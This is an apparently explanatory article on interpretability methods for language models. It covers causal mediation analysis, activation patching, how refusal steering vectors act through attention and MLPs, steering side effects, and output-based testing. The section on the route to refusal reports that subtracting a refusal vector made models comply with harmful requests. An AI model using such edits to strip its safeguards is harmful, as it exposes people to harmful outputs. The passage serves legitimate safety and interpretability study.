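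Causal mediation analysis tests whether one effect depends on the other. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied it to language models to trace how gender bias reaches the output, and *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers also know it as activation patching. Here the researcher applies an edit and then patches a later variable back to its original value:

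1. Run the prompt without the edit, and save the later activation *x* and the logit difference.
2. Run it with the edit, and record the gain in the logit difference. Suppose it is 3.0.
3. Run it with the edit again, but reset the internal variable when the calculation reaches the later site. If a unit vector *w* represents the variable and *x̂* is the activation there, the new activation is *x̂* + (*w·x* − *w·x̂*)*w*.
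4. Record the gain again. Suppose it is now 0.6.

The gain has fallen from 3.0 to 0.6, so about 80% of the edit's effect depends on the variable. If the gain had stayed at 3.0, the change in the probe's output would have been a side effect.

The 80% figure assumes that the effects are additive. To check this, the researcher can put the variable's edited value into an otherwise unedited run. If they are additive, this alone should give a gain of 2.4. Suppose it gives only 1.0. The rest of the edit produces 0.6 by itself, so the remaining 1.4 appears only when both are present. The variable then accounts for between 33% and 80% of the effect, depending on how much of that 1.4 the researcher attributes to it. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that a clean division into direct and indirect effects is guaranteed only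 in linear models.

The figure also assumes that resetting the variable causes no new disturbance, but the reset mixes two runs and so can create an unnatural activation, as other patches can. Two controls should leave the gain close to 3.0: moving the activation the same distance in random directions, and resetting a variable that the verb doesn't depend on, such as the number of "cabinet".

The share also depends on which variable the researcher resets. If *w* overlaps with the direction that promotes "are", the reset will also remove part of any direct push towards that word, and the share will be too high. If the model stores number in several directions and the researcher resets only one, the share will be too low. Resetting every activation at a later layer would trivially remove the whole effect. Later layers can also distort the result by compensating for an edit. McGrath and colleagues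 distinguish an edit's total effect, which includes such responses, from its direct effect on the output.

A large mediated share shows that the answer depends on the variable, but not what the variable means. The variable might only encode which verb comes next. We can investigate what it means by varying the later computation, as Shih and colleagues did with their register edit.

### The route from an edit to a refusal

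Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used the same kind of holding step to find which parts of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B carry a refusal vector's effect. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones.

An attention head's scores determine which positions it reads from, and its values determine what it copies from them. For each new token, Cheng and colleagues ran the model without steering, saved either the scores or the values, and used the saved copy in the steered run. Holding the scores fixed weakened steering's effect on compliance rates by an average of 8.8 percentage points, while holding the values fixed weakened it by 64 points. In Llama, for example, steering towards refusal cut compliance with harmless requests to 3%. Compliance was 14% with the scores held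 fixed and 99% with the values held fixed.

Refusal steering mostly changes what attention copies and has little effect on where attention reads from. Many of the effects Tanyel and Ayvaz found with DAS instead depended mostly on where attention reads from, since they largely disappeared when the researchers held attention patterns fixed. How an edit acts on attention evidently depends on the edit and the task.

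Cheng and colleagues also removed the vector from the inputs to the MLPs, which weakened steering by 45 points. Adding the 64 points for attention values gives 109, more than steering could have changed the compliance rate. The two routes overlap because an MLP's altered output can pass into the values of later attention heads, so shares from separate holding tests shouldn't be added together.

About 10% of the connections between components were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. Steering vectors from three training methods relied on nearly the same connections, even though their pairwise cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. Edits that differ where they are applied can therefore converge later in the network.

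These experiments trace the path to refusal but don't test whether a judgement of harm is part of it. One could combine them with Zhao and colleagues' method by steering towards refusal while holding the harmfulness signal at its original value. If the model still refused, the refusal would not depend on that signal.

### Side effects that one readout misses

An edit can have the intended internal and behavioural effects and still change much else. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness or refusal, and had another language model rate the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while steering in random directions changed ratings by only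 about 0.007 points.

Many edits made answers either longer and more elaborate or shorter and plainer, and this pattern explained about 64% of the variation. A researcher who measured only "thoroughness" might think an edit had affected thoroughness specifically when it had changed answers in this more general way. Side effects also weren't always symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

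Ong and colleagues then compared internal and behavioural effects across many behaviours. They steered each model, applied probes for the other behaviours four or five layers later, and used the changes in the probes' scores to predict the changes in the ratings. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.27 to 0.45. Noise in the ratings can't explain most of the shortfall, because repeated measurements of the side effects agreed at 0.79 to 0.91. The probes' scores gave some information about which behaviours would change, but they were a poor substitute for measuring behaviour.

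The researchers could predict side effects about as well without steering the model. They used ordinary text to learn a map from activations at the edited layer to those at the later one, then passed each steering vector through this map before applying the probes. For the largest predicted side effects, this method got the direction right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. Its predictions of size were less accurate than predictions based only on which behaviours tend to change. These predictions are therefore most useful for deciding which outputs to test.

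### When control is the only aim

Someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour may not care how the edit works. On this view, an edit that works through an unusual mechanism is as good as any other if it keeps working and does no damage, and both can be tested by examining the model's outputs. Internal checks take effort and can also be wrong.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) shows how much output tests can establish. Raj steered four models on seven behaviours and chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within a set limit. Raj then fixed the settings and tested them on new data. The effects on behaviour carried over very well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two datasets. The learned directions also did much better than random directions of equal length, directions from shuffled labels, and directions matched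 for how much they disturbed unrelated outputs.

Keeping the losses within the limit was harder. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed both the behavioural and the benchmark tests on new data, compared with 72.7% at three points. Some of the failures at the one-point limit may be due to sampling error. An edit that changes 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse, does no net harm. But the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its net effect will be about one point below zero, so it would fail roughly half the time.

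Raj's later tests show the main weakness of relying on outputs. Some settings that passed the protected benchmarks still damaged abilities those benchmarks didn't cover, and effects on multiple-choice questions did not always carry over to free-form answers. The natural remedy is to test more outputs, and internal measurements can help researchers choose which ones. If a steering vector for concise answers also shifts the reading of a refusal probe at a later layer, the researcher should test the model's refusals before using the vector.
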